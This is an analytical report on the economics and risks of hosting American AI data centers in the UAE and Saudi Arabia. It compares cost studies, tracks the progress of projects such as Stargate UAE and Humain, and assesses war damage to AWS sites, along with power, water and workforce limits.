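GovAI and Carnegie disagree less than it appears from their headlines. GovAI compared costs, so opening two months earlier made no difference to its result. It also left out the time needed to connect especially large sites to the grid, where the UAE may have its biggest advantage. Carnegie compared the value of the sites, which includes revenue and so depends on when that revenue starts. It found a 3.5% advantage for the UAE, which is small enough to be consistent with GovAI's finding that costs are similar.

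The studies' agreement on costs is weaker evidence than it looks, because they build on one another. Epoch AI developed its cost model from an earlier one by GovAI's Amelia Michael, who also wrote the UAE comparison. Epoch AI assumed newer chips and a larger site, which helped lower the estimated annual cost from $10.8 million to $8.5 million per megawatt. Carnegie's researchers then used Epoch AI's estimates of what a data center costs to build. An error in Michael's model could affect all three studies.

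If the Gulf isn't cheaper, American companies must have other reasons to build there. GovAI suggests subsidies, the hope that costs will fall, business opportunities that come with the investment, and protection against delays in the United States. Only the last has much to do with restrictions at home.

### Saudi Arabia and Malaysia

The case for cheap power is stronger in Saudi Arabia. Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Energy*, assume that a data center pays 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the official Saudi rate for cloud computing and a little over half the American price in Epoch AI's model. KAPSARC, a Saudi research centre that advises the kingdom's energy authorities, ran the study jointly with another Saudi institute, which is a reason for some caution about its favourable conclusions. Saudi Arabia had also not yet decided what AI data centers would pay.

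The heat offsets part of the saving from cheaper electricity. Cooling and other overhead typically add 50% to the electricity a Saudi data center uses for computing, while Epoch AI assumes they add 14% at an American AI site. Including this overhead, the electricity for each kilowatt-hour of computing costs 7.2 cents in Saudi Arabia and 9.5 cents in the United States. The difference would save a 100 MW site about $14 million a year, or 1.7% of its total cost.

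Alshehri and colleagues estimate that a Saudi data center can perform a billion billion calculations for $0.51. They compare this with an earlier estimate of $1.00 to $1.20, which assumed higher electricity prices and less efficient chips. Almost all of the difference comes from the better chips, which a company could install anywhere. With chips only as efficient as those in the earlier study, the Saudi figure rises to $1.07, about 3% below the middle of the earlier range.

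They probably also overstate the importance of cheap power. In their model, doubling the electricity price raises the cost of computing by at least 10%, compared with 7% in Epoch AI's. This is partly because they assume a site costs $10,000 per kilowatt to build and equip, which is about what KPMG's figures give for a European cloud data center without servers. Adding the full price of modern AI chips would make electricity a smaller share of the total cost.

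Their clearest result is that having enough customers affects costs more than electricity prices do. At a Saudi site running at a tenth of its capacity, the same billion billion calculations cost more than $3.40, nearly seven times as much as at a busy one. Cheap power cannot make up for that, so Saudi Arabia needs tenants as much as power stations.

The Carnegie, GovAI and McKinsey comparisons leave out Malaysia, even though one of the world's five largest AI sites is in Johor. The best available figure is for grid connections. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that new data centers wait less than three years for one in Malaysia, compared with one to three years across the United States and up to seven in Northern Virginia. Connections may therefore be much faster in Malaysia than in the busiest American market, but these figures do not show that they are faster than in the United States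 as a whole.

### How much delay makes it worth going abroad

Carnegie's figures make it possible to estimate how long an American delay would have to be before a company should accept a more expensive or dangerous site in the UAE. The Emirati site begins with a lead of about $350 million. Each month of extra delay in the United States costs roughly $60 million if the delay is short, and $45 million to $50 million if it lasts a year or more. The break-even point is therefore:

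Months of extra US delay = (penalty in the UAE − $350 million) / (cost of one month's delay)

If the result is negative, the UAE is already the better choice. Suppose war risk, insurance and political uncertainty together reduce the UAE site's value by $1 billion, a tenth of the American site's value. The company should still build in the United States unless it expects an extra delay of 13 or 14 months there.

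In the short-war scenario, the UAE site is about $170 million behind the American one, and a further three-month delay in the United States would make them equal. In the prolonged-war scenario, the gap is $780 million, and that further delay would have to last 16 or 17 months.

Protecting a site against attack would not by itself remove the UAE's lead, and it would matter less than insurance and lost time. Perimeter walls and server protection could add about 5 to 7% to the cost of a data center, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. Even if that applied to the whole $3.5 billion to $4 billion investment, it would add $175 million to $280 million.

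Trump's proposed tax on building abroad has no rate yet, but a one-off charge of about 10% of the investment would cancel the UAE site's $350 million advantage. If building in the United States took a year longer, that advantage would grow to about $890 million, and the charge would have to be nearly a quarter of the investment to keep the company in the United States.

These calculations apply to a delay at the best American site available to a company, which may not be its first choice. Every good American site would face delays of a year or more only if restrictions were much broader than those now in force, or the power shortage were much worse. The company would then have to compare the UAE with Finland and Canada too.

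The break-even point also depends on the size of the UAE's starting lead, which is uncertain. If the UAE were no faster and no cheaper than the United States, every result would rise by six to eight months, and a short war would put the UAE about nine or ten months behind.

### What the models leave out

A 100 MW site is a tenth the size of the largest AI data centers now running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that their financial results also hold at 1 GW, because the cost of most equipment rises in proportion to its power. The timelines may not hold at that size, because on-site gas turbines work well for hundreds of megawatts but are hard to rely on for gigawatts. The biggest American sites therefore depend more on the grid and its connection queues. A government that can order its utility to supply a gigawatt might save a developer far more than two months, though neither the Carnegie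 model nor GovAI's can show how much.

Cheap capital could matter more than cheap electricity. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* describes the region as "flush with cheap energy and capital". The Carnegie model applies the same 6% discount rate to every country because it assumes that a large American technology company pays for the site. If a Gulf sovereign fund paid instead and accepted a 4% return, the annual charge for chips that last five years would fall by about 5%. That would save more money than halving the price of electricity would. The fund would in effect subsidise the project, and it could withdraw the subsidy if its priorities changed.

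The cost of political risk is harder to estimate. A US administration could delay the export licence for the chips or attach new conditions to it. A six-month wait for a licence would cost about as much as a six-month wait for power, which alone would cancel the UAE's lead. A company that trains its most valuable AI models abroad also risks having the weights stolen or losing access to the site in a crisis, and the model includes neither risk.

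In the models, a company also chooses only one site, but hyperscalers build many. Chips usually arrive near the end of construction, so a hyperscaler can start building in Texas and Abu Dhabi at the same time and install them at whichever site is ready first. A second site becomes more valuable as American timelines become less predictable, even if the average wait stays at 24 months.

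## What have the UAE and Saudi Arabia agreed to host, and what has been built?

The UAE and Saudi Arabia together plan to host more than 11 GW of AI data centers, nearly three-quarters of the capacity of all 96 sites that Epoch AI follows. Very little of this has been built. By early December 2026, the largest project had two finished buildings with 200 MW of capacity, and engineers were still getting them ready for use.

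### The UAE–US AI Campus

President Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled the largest of these plans, an AI campus, in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025. The campus will cover 10 square miles, have 5 GW of capacity and run on nuclear, solar and gas power, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is building it. American companies will help operate it, and the two governments have reserved its computing for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

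The Commerce Department presents the campus as a base for serving the region, since nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles (3,200 km). A signal in optical fibre takes about 32 milliseconds to travel that distance and back, which is fast enough for almost any use of AI. But a developer could also train models there for customers anywhere.

Only the first 1 GW has a publicly known main user. In May 2025, Emirati leaders were still seeking tenants for the rest, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). Since the Iranian attacks of 2026, officials have been planning to spread the remaining capacity across several sites. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, warns that such projects could become high-tech real estate without servers if Western hyperscalers don't make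 long-term commitments.

### Who pays for Stargate UAE and who uses it

The first 1 GW is Stargate UAE, which OpenAI announced a week after the campus. Its partners are G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Stargate is OpenAI's US data center programme with Oracle and SoftBank, and OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the Abu Dhabi cluster as the programme's first site abroad.

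G42 pays for the buildings, and its subsidiary Khazna Data Centers builds them. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the site. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. If that is right, OpenAI gets a gigawatt of computing without raising the money to build it. Epoch AI estimates the full cluster will cost $37.9 billion, while Reuters has put it at $30 billion.

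OpenAI's role has become a little less certain. The company has cut back its plans for Stargate sites in other foreign countries, and the campus has stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase, according to a Bloomberg story in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah, *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). OpenAI says it is making good progress in the UAE. The name change doesn't mean that OpenAI has given up the computing capacity, and if it did give it up, G42 could find another approved American tenant.

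### The dates promised and met

In May 2025 the partners promised the first 200 MW for 2026. That December, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala, told a conference that the first phase would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, as reported in The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). More than 5,000 people were then working on the site. By June 2026 the forecast had moved to the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026), and in September Khazna said the first phase was on track for the fourth quarter.

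*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on December 8 that the two buildings are complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site is entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and networks before customers can rely on them. The project therefore missed Al Mubarak's date by at least two months, a small delay for a site built partly during a war. It could still meet the original promise if some of the computing starts before the end of December.

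Epoch AI's record of the site is consistent with this account. Workers began clearing land in June 2025, and a satellite image from November 16, 2025 shows two partly constructed buildings and no clear sign of others. Epoch AI expected the two buildings to start operating around December 1, 2026, with 200 MW of IT power, about 253,000 H100-equivalents and a cost of $7.6 billion. On November 18, 2026, it still listed no capacity as operating. Its latest high-resolution image was a year old by then, so the December forecast was based largely on the pace of construction in 2025. The news that both buildings are finished suggests that forecast was close, even if commissioning delays the opening until 2027.

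A separate calculation also supports Epoch AI's estimate of computing capacity. The partners plan to use Nvidia's GB300 systems. The market research firm TrendForce estimates that a server with 72 of these chips draws about 140 kW, so 200 MW could power about 1,400 servers, or 100,000 chips, according to Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025). With that many chips, Epoch AI's estimate implies that each does the work of about two and a half H100s, which is reasonable for this generation.

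The project gives only weak support to the idea that the Gulf builds unusually fast. If commissioning takes no more than three months, the campus should match the 22 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated for the UAE, counting from the May 2025 announcement. But they based that estimate largely on this same project. OpenAI's site in Abilene had its first chips running after 13 months. Khazna has also been building a similar 100 MW data center in Ajman, another emirate, which was close to delivery in December 2026 but is more than a year late.

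### When the full gigawatt might open

Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to reach 1 GW in January 2028, with about 2 million H100-equivalents. Its optimistic case assumes that work on eight more 100 MW buildings started all at once in December 2025 and takes a year and a half, like the first two. The January 2028 estimate allows some extra months for staggered starts. The full cluster would cost about five times as much as the first phase and have about eight times its computing capacity.

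January 2028 now looks early for all eight buildings to be ready. In December 2026, Khazna was only mobilising for the next phase. Mobilising normally means bringing workers and equipment to the site. If all eight buildings start in January 2027 and take 18 months each, they will be ready in mid-2028. Staggered starts would delay completion further, unless work on some buildings had already begun in 2026.

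### How large this is beside American construction

The first 200 MW is about a fifth of the IT power of Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, and less than half that of the site already running in Johor Bahru, Malaysia. Its 253,000 H100-equivalents are 23% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis.

It is more useful to compare the first phase in Abu Dhabi with a year of American construction, though the figure for that is rough. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a tenth of the world's total, so the world had roughly 20 million. Assuming the United States received three-quarters of the chips added in 2026, it gained about 35 million H100-equivalents if world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, or about 15 million if growth slowed to a doubling. The first phase in Abu Dhabi equals 0.7% of the higher figure and 1.7% of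 the lower one.

At 1 GW, Stargate UAE would have nearly twice the computing capacity that Colossus 2 has today, because its later buildings will use better chips. But it would probably not be among the very largest sites by then. If the record power capacity for a single site keeps doubling every ten months, the largest site will have about 2.7 GW in January 2028.

Microsoft alone plans to add more than five times the full 5 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus. It aims to have 38 GW of data center capacity worldwide by 2032 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft plans 38 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032*). It has about 12 GW now, including capacity it rents (ServerNews, 2026, *Microsoft намерена получить 38 ГВт мощностей ЦОД к 2032 году*).

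### Microsoft's sites in the UAE

Microsoft started earlier than OpenAI in the UAE and pays for much more of its own equipment there. It has committed to spend $15.2 billion from 2023 to the end of the decade. By the end of 2025 it had spent about $7.3 billion, including $4.6 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure and $1.5 billion on a stake in G42, according to NTD's *Microsoft Increases UAE Investment to $15.2 Billion*. The stake gave Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, a seat on G42's board. Microsoft plans to spend more than $5.5 billion of the remaining $7.9 billion on expanding its infrastructure.

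Microsoft, unlike Stargate UAE, has had AI chips running in the country for some time. Techzine's *Microsoft expands AI cloud with billions in Gulf region* reports that by November 2025 the company had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there and US permission to ship the equivalent of another 60,400. An H100 is roughly three times as fast as an A100, so together they equal about 26,000 H100s, a tenth of Stargate UAE's first phase. The chips go into Microsoft's own data centers, and the company says they support the UAE's people and institutions. Most of this looks like ordinary expansion to serve local customers.

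In November 2025, Microsoft and G42 announced a 200 MW expansion that Khazna would deliver, with the first capacity due before the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report on LexisNexis. At Stargate UAE's computing capacity per megawatt, the 60,400 A100-equivalents would need about 15 MW, so Microsoft must either install many more AI chips or use much of the expansion for ordinary cloud services. Microsoft's planned $5.5 billion would roughly pay for the AI chips needed to fill the expansion if Khazna paid for the buildings.

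Despite the war, Microsoft plans to spend at least $10 billion in the Gulf by 2030, according to *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf* (Warner, 2026). Some of that may overlap with the money it had already promised the UAE.

### Humain and Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's plans centre on Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Humain intends to build more than 6 GW of computing capacity and says the work is on schedule despite the war. Its first agreements, in May 2025, were much smaller. It planned to install up to 500 MW of chips from AMD and 500 MW from Nvidia over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s in 2026, according to SemiAnalysis.

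Construction is at an early stage. In September 2026, MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported that Humain and DataVolt, a Saudi data center developer, had begun the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus on the Red Sea coast. In October, Humain was still inviting bids to build a 100 MW site in Riyadh, with an option to double it. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) puts that contract at about $1 billion. This is close to the cost per megawatt of a European data center without servers, so the chips will probably add several times that amount. Humain hoped to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. At the cost per megawatt that Epoch AI gives for Stargate UAE, that would pay for less than 70 MW, including chips.

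In October 2026, Humain announced up to 84 MW of additional Nvidia capacity, including 50 MW for an unnamed US customer (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). It expects about 27,000 chips, with the first arriving in the last quarter of 2026 and newer ones in 2027 (EconoTimes, *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026). The 50 MW is a plausible case of relocation, because an American company is renting computing far from home, but the company could also be using it to serve its own customers in the region.

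Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is working with Humain on what the companies call an AI Zone, under a $5 billion agreement announced in May 2025. In September 2026, Amazon said it would provide up to 50 MW by 2028 (Rijo, 2026, *AWS commits $5.3 billion, 50MW capacity to Saudi AI Zone by 2028*). At Stargate UAE's cost per megawatt, 50 MW would cost about $1.9 billion, well under half of the original sum.

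Amazon is also spending $5.3 billion on ordinary cloud data centers in Saudi Arabia, due to open in December 2026. It announced them in March 2024, long before New York's moratorium, and they will let customers keep data inside the kingdom, according to ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026). Microsoft planned to open a Saudi cloud region in November 2026. Both companies would very probably have built these sites whatever local governments in the United States decided.

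### Announced capacity and built capacity

| Project | Announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus, including Stargate UAE | 5 GW | 200 MW in commissioning; next phase mobilising |
| Khazna's data center in Ajman | 100 MW | Close to delivery |
| Microsoft's expansion with Khazna | 200 MW | First capacity due by the end of 2026 |
| Humain | More than 6 GW | 100 MW under construction at Oxagon; 100 MW at tender in Riyadh in October |

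Finished and nearly finished buildings in the first two rows have room for 300 MW, less than 3% of the total announced. Adding Microsoft's expansion and the Oxagon building makes 600 MW, or about 5%. The 600 MW excludes Humain's 84 MW of Nvidia chips and Amazon's 50 MW because they may go into buildings already counted.

The low percentage means that companies and governments can still reverse their plans for most of the Gulf's capacity. The projects aren't necessarily failing, since large campuses take years to build and the one in Abu Dhabi was only 19 months old. SemiAnalysis, which was enthusiastic about the deals, forecast in May 2025 that the Middle East would have more than 6 GW of data centers operating by 2030. That would be a little over half of what the UAE and Saudi Arabia have announced.

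Announcements in dollars are even harder to interpret. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) values the region's planned data centers at $153 billion. If that includes chips, it would buy about 4 GW of capacity at Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt for Stargate UAE. If it covers only buildings and their power and cooling equipment, it could pay for 13 to 15 GW.

### What the hosts want

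The UAE and Saudi governments want income that doesn't depend on oil and gas. They have land, energy and capital, which they can combine to sell AI computing. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has described AI services as a possible export for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

The UAE also wants advanced chips and models for its own use. Its agreement with OpenAI includes nationwide access to ChatGPT. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the completed cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. In November 2026, OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

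Hosting gives a small country some influence over American companies that need its capital and power. But in return, the UAE had to agree to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

### Gulf money in American data centers

The UAE is to invest a dollar in AI infrastructure in the United States for every dollar it puts into the Abu Dhabi campus, according to Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the Emirati-funded infrastructure in the United States would be "at least as large and powerful" as that in the UAE. If all of this money paid for new computing, each gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would be matched by about one gigawatt in the United States.

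The real effect is probably much smaller. The UAE had already promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States before the deal, so some of the matching money may have been coming anyway. Investors can also buy data centers that already exist. In July 2026, a group including the American asset manager BlackRock and MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment company, completed its purchase of Aligned Data Centers, an American developer, at a value of $40 billion. The purchase did not in itself add any computing. Rahman (2026) reports in *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition* that the group also committed $5 billion more to Aligned. That money is more likely to pay for new capacity.

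Gulf investors are also among the main backers of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. In July 2026, MGX raised $49 billion for one of the largest funds ever for AI deals, and Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion that autumn. The companies can spend this money wherever they find chips and power, and so far most of the new chips have gone to the United States.

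More capital can shorten American grid queues only if some of it goes into power. Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state-owned clean energy company, recently completed a $950 million solar and battery project in the United States and wants up to 25 GW there by 2030, according to The National's *Masdar completes $950m solar and battery storage project in US* (2026). Solar and wind farms produce much less than their full capacity on average, and data centers will not use all of that power, but Emirati money could still help relieve the power shortage that makes Abu Dhabi attractive to American developers.

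Some Gulf companies run data centers in the United States or have promised to fund them. DataVolt has promised $20 billion for American data centers. In May 2025, G42's cloud business had a 10 MW site in Fort Worth, Texas, and a 70 MW campus in upstate New York that SemiAnalysis thought could pass 200 MW in 2026. If it did, G42 has as much capacity in New York as in the first phase of its UAE campus.

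## How do war, power supply and security limit the Gulf as a host?

War has damaged data centers in the Gulf but has not stopped companies from building more. Even in peacetime, the supply of power and labour would probably limit the region to about 1 GW of new AI capacity a year until 2030, a small fraction of what the United States adds. American security analysts also question which AI work should be done there.

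### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

The war began at the end of February 2026 with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran, which responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, drones struck two AWS data centers in the UAE, and another landed near a third in Bahrain, according to AWS in Fortune (2026). The strikes caused structural damage and cut power to the buildings, and water from fire suppression caused more damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscaler's cloud services.

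Reports give different numbers of damaged sites, mostly because they cover different attacks:

| Date in 2026 | Sites with damage |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Two in the UAE, one in Bahrain |
| Probably April 1 | Several in Bahrain |
| July | Two in Bahrain, at Zallaq and Askar |

The April attack is the least certain. Panchbhai, in *Amazon's Bahrain Data Centers Hit by Recent Iranian Military Strikes*, cites the Financial Times but says only that the attack happened on a Wednesday. On April 1, a Wednesday, the database company MongoDB's status log for customers, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), first listed the AWS services in Bahrain as out of operation.

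Satellite images support Iran's claim that its missiles hit two sites in July, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. ICTbusiness reports that Batelco, Bahrain's main telecoms operator, runs the Askar site and hosts AWS equipment there. A count of Amazon's own buildings might therefore leave it out. In total, Iran has damaged at least four sites with AWS equipment, two in each country. The total is higher if the Bahrain site damaged in March was neither Zallaq nor Askar.

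The damage in the UAE may be worse than officials have said. The investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down or distorted the effects of Iranian drone strikes, according to DW.

### Six months without full service

AWS divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, which have separate buildings and power. Customers who keep copies of their data in two zones can recover from a fire or power cut in one. The UAE region has three zones, and the March 1 attack disabled two of them at once. The usual recovery plans therefore failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

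AWS at first expected recovery to take at least a day. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* reports that by April 30 AWS expected it to take several months, had suspended billing in the UAE and listed 37 services there as disrupted. daily.dev puts the charges waived in the two countries at $150 million after two months.

On September 15, AWS told customers that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE's zones. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that AWS was replacing the equipment but gave no date for full service. The damage in Bahrain covered several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its backup systems to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026).

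Most customers had resumed work in other AWS regions by then. Careem, a ride-hailing company in Dubai, moved its systems overnight. An AI developer could also protect its model weights by copying them elsewhere, since they fit on a few disks. Replacing the chips would be much harder. The first two buildings of Stargate UAE cost about $7.6 billion including equipment, and a developer that lost them might not find 200 MW of AI computing to rent elsewhere.

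### The threat to Stargate UAE

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. It included a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Iran is not known to have hit the campus.

Air defenses have stopped most of what Iran fired at the Gulf. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, counts 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones up to May 6, of which 403, or about 5%, got through. Soliman, of the Middle East Institute in Washington, concludes that the Gulf states can defend AI data centers. But one hit can shut a building for months. If Iran sent 20 drones at one campus and defenders had a 95% chance of stopping each, there would be about a 64%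 chance that at least one got through.

ACLED, which records armed conflicts, found much weaker protection. It counted 49 attacks on non-military infrastructure in the UAE by July 30, 40 of which caused damage. The findings probably differ because Soliman's total includes many drones that never got near an identifiable target. ACLED's *The Gulf's critical infrastructure presents a lasting vulnerability for Iran to exploit* (2026) also warns that interceptor stocks have fallen. American forces have reportedly let through some missiles and drones that did not threaten US troops.

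The danger to the UAE fell after the spring. All but two of the 49 attacks came before the early April ceasefire, and ACLED recorded none from June 18 to the end of July. By then the UAE had restored flights and trade with Iran. ACLED expects this calm to end if Iran's infrastructure comes under heavy attack, which depends largely on U.S. and Israeli decisions. The United States and Iran were exchanging strikes again around the start of September.

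Saudi Arabia has suffered less. ACLED counted 27 attacks on non-military infrastructure there, all on energy, government or diplomatic sites, and defenders intercepted 18 of them.

### A dispersed campus

The UAE now seems likely to build much of its 5 GW project at several sites instead of one. Four of the six people who spoke to Reuters in September described a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering putting some facilities underground, and those holding the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The sources also expected interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling.

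Neither the UAE government nor G42 has confirmed this plan. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final decision, or how the changes would affect costs and dates. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and the project's details were under continuous review. The idea is at least consistent with plans for Dubai's new airport, which may also have some of its infrastructure underground, according to Warner (2026), in *UAE infrastructure moves underground*.

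The construction still going on at the original site is consistent with the reported redesign. Two of Reuters' sources expected the 1 GW first phase to continue there, with some added protection against air attack. Khazna can therefore build the next 800 MW beside the two finished buildings while officials decide where to put the other 4 GW.

Spreading out the sites would stop Iran from disabling the whole project by hitting one substation or cooling plant. But each 100 MW building would still be a target worth nearly $4 billion, and every new site would need its own grid connection and backup systems. Spreading out the sites would do little harm to inference but would make the project less useful for training very large models.

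Brookings warns that reinforced buildings, jamming and air defences are expensive and may not stop a sustained attack by cheap drones. They also do little to keep a data center running if Iran hits the power system that supplies it.

### Insurance, ports and workers

The war has made insurance much more expensive, although data center owners have not published what they pay. At the 5% annual premium that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, insuring the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would cost $380 million a year, and insuring the full gigawatt would cost $1.9 billion.

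G42 probably owns the chips there as well as the buildings, so most of this risk would fall on Abu Dhabi, which may choose to bear it uninsured. Soliman notes that Gulf states provide the capital in many such deals, which greatly reduces the risk to American companies. Microsoft has more to lose because it has more of its own money in Emirati data centers.

Shipping is also vulnerable. ACLED counted 16 attacks on the UAE's ports and airports, including Jebel Ali, Dubai's main container port, and Abu Dhabi's international airport. Chips can arrive by air, but large transformers and generators usually come by sea, and ships can reach Jebel Ali only through the Strait of Hormuz, where the war has interrupted traffic. Developers could instead ship equipment to Fujairah, an Emirati port outside the strait, and truck it from there. Humain's Oxagon site is on the Red Sea, so ships can reach it without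 passing through the strait.

The Washington Post reported that work on the Abu Dhabi campus continued during the worst of the fighting, with extra measures to protect workers. It is unknown how many engineers left or turned down jobs. The specialists who install and test AI servers are in demand in many countries, so Gulf employers may have to pay them more while the danger lasts.

Jacopo Pichelli, who advises data center operators in the region, told The Washington Post that local investors were undeterred but some international ones preferred to wait. Brookfield, a large asset manager, has confirmed that its $20 billion partnership with Qatar's sovereign fund will go ahead. In March, investors and analysts expected Europe to benefit as companies spread their data across more places, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026).

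Soliman argues that threats often strengthen a government's commitment to an industry, citing Taiwan's chipmakers. That is a good reason to expect the UAE to keep building, but a weaker guide to what OpenAI or Microsoft will do, because Taiwan's chipmakers were in their home country and American companies can build elsewhere. Soliman was also writing in May, before the July attacks on Bahrain and before AWS admitted it could not recover some customers' data.

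### A quarter of the UAE's electricity

The full 5 GW project is large for a country of the UAE's size, even though power is supposed to be the Gulf's great advantage. Zanon estimates that it could use a quarter as much power as the country does now, which implies that current demand is about 20 GW. A rough calculation also puts the project's average demand at about 5 GW. If 5 GW is the IT power and the chips draw 70% of it on average, they need 3.5 GW. Cooling and other overhead in a hot climate might add 30 to 50%, for a total of 4.6 to 5.3 GW.

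The first gigawatt would need about a fifth of that, or 5% of current demand, which the grid can probably absorb. The full project would need new capacity equivalent to Barakah, the UAE's only nuclear power station, which has four reactors and a capacity of 5.6 GW. Barakah's first reactor took eight years to build and connect to the grid, so new reactors would come too late for any data center due by 2030.

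Most of the extra electricity before then will have to come from gas and solar. Generating 5 GW around the clock in efficient gas plants would take 7 to 8 billion cubic metres of gas a year, roughly a tenth of what the UAE uses now. The gas probably exists, but turbines are scarce, and Emirati utilities are competing for them with American developers. Solar farms are quicker to build, but they produce nothing at night, so supplying a constant 1 GW takes 4 or 5 GW of panels plus very large batteries.

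Heat makes the power problem worse. Air conditioning pushes the country's electricity use to its peak on summer afternoons, when data centers also need the most cooling. Utilities must build for that peak, so a new campus needs more generating capacity than its average consumption would require.

Iran has also attacked the energy system. Of the attacks on non-military infrastructure that ACLED counted across the Gulf, 48% targeted energy facilities, including oil sites, power stations and desalination plants. One target in the UAE was the Habshan gas complex. An attack that cut the gas supply to power stations could stop computing at several data centers without hitting any of them.

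### Water

Water is less of a constraint than it seems. Operators can cool data centers by evaporating water or with chillers, which use more electricity but very little water. At a typical rate of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, a 1 GW site that relied entirely on evaporation would use about 30,000 cubic metres a day. The UAE gets most of its drinking water by desalinating seawater, and desalinating the site's daily supply would take about 5 MW of power, less than 1% of what the chips use.

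Desalination plants are vulnerable, though. Egypt Independent lists threats to them among the war's risks to data centers, and Iran has repeatedly hit Kuwait's Shuayba power and desalination plant. In a water shortage, a government would presumably supply homes before data centers. Chillers avoid this risk but use more electricity.

### How much the Gulf could add each year

The UAE and Saudi Arabia could probably add 0.5 to 1 GW of AI capacity a year from 2027 to 2030. They have built more slowly so far. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi took about 18 months, and the UAE has been completing roughly 0.2 GW a year, even counting Khazna's late 100 MW site in Ajman.

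The pace should rise, because more projects are now under way. If Khazna finishes the other 800 MW of Stargate UAE by the end of 2028, it will add 0.4 GW a year. Soliman reports that Humain is aiming for 1.9 GW by 2030, which requires adding nearly 0.5 GW a year. MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026) describes a 200 MW campus that, together with Microsoft's 200 MW expansion, would add about 0.1 GW a year. In total, these projects would add 1 GW a year if all of them finish on time. Large projects often run late, and Humain has barely begun, so 0.5 GW a year is a reasonable lower estimate.

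Going much faster would require a large workforce. If each project takes 18 months, completing 1 GW every year means having 1.5 GW under construction at any time. At the Abu Dhabi campus's ratio of 5,000 workers to 200 MW, that would take about 37,500 people, though builders may need fewer as they repeat the same design. Meeting SemiAnalysis' 2025 forecast of more than 6 GW in the Middle East by 2030 would now require completing about 1.5 GW a year. At the same ratio, that would take over 50,000 workers, many of them recruited from abroad during or just after a war.

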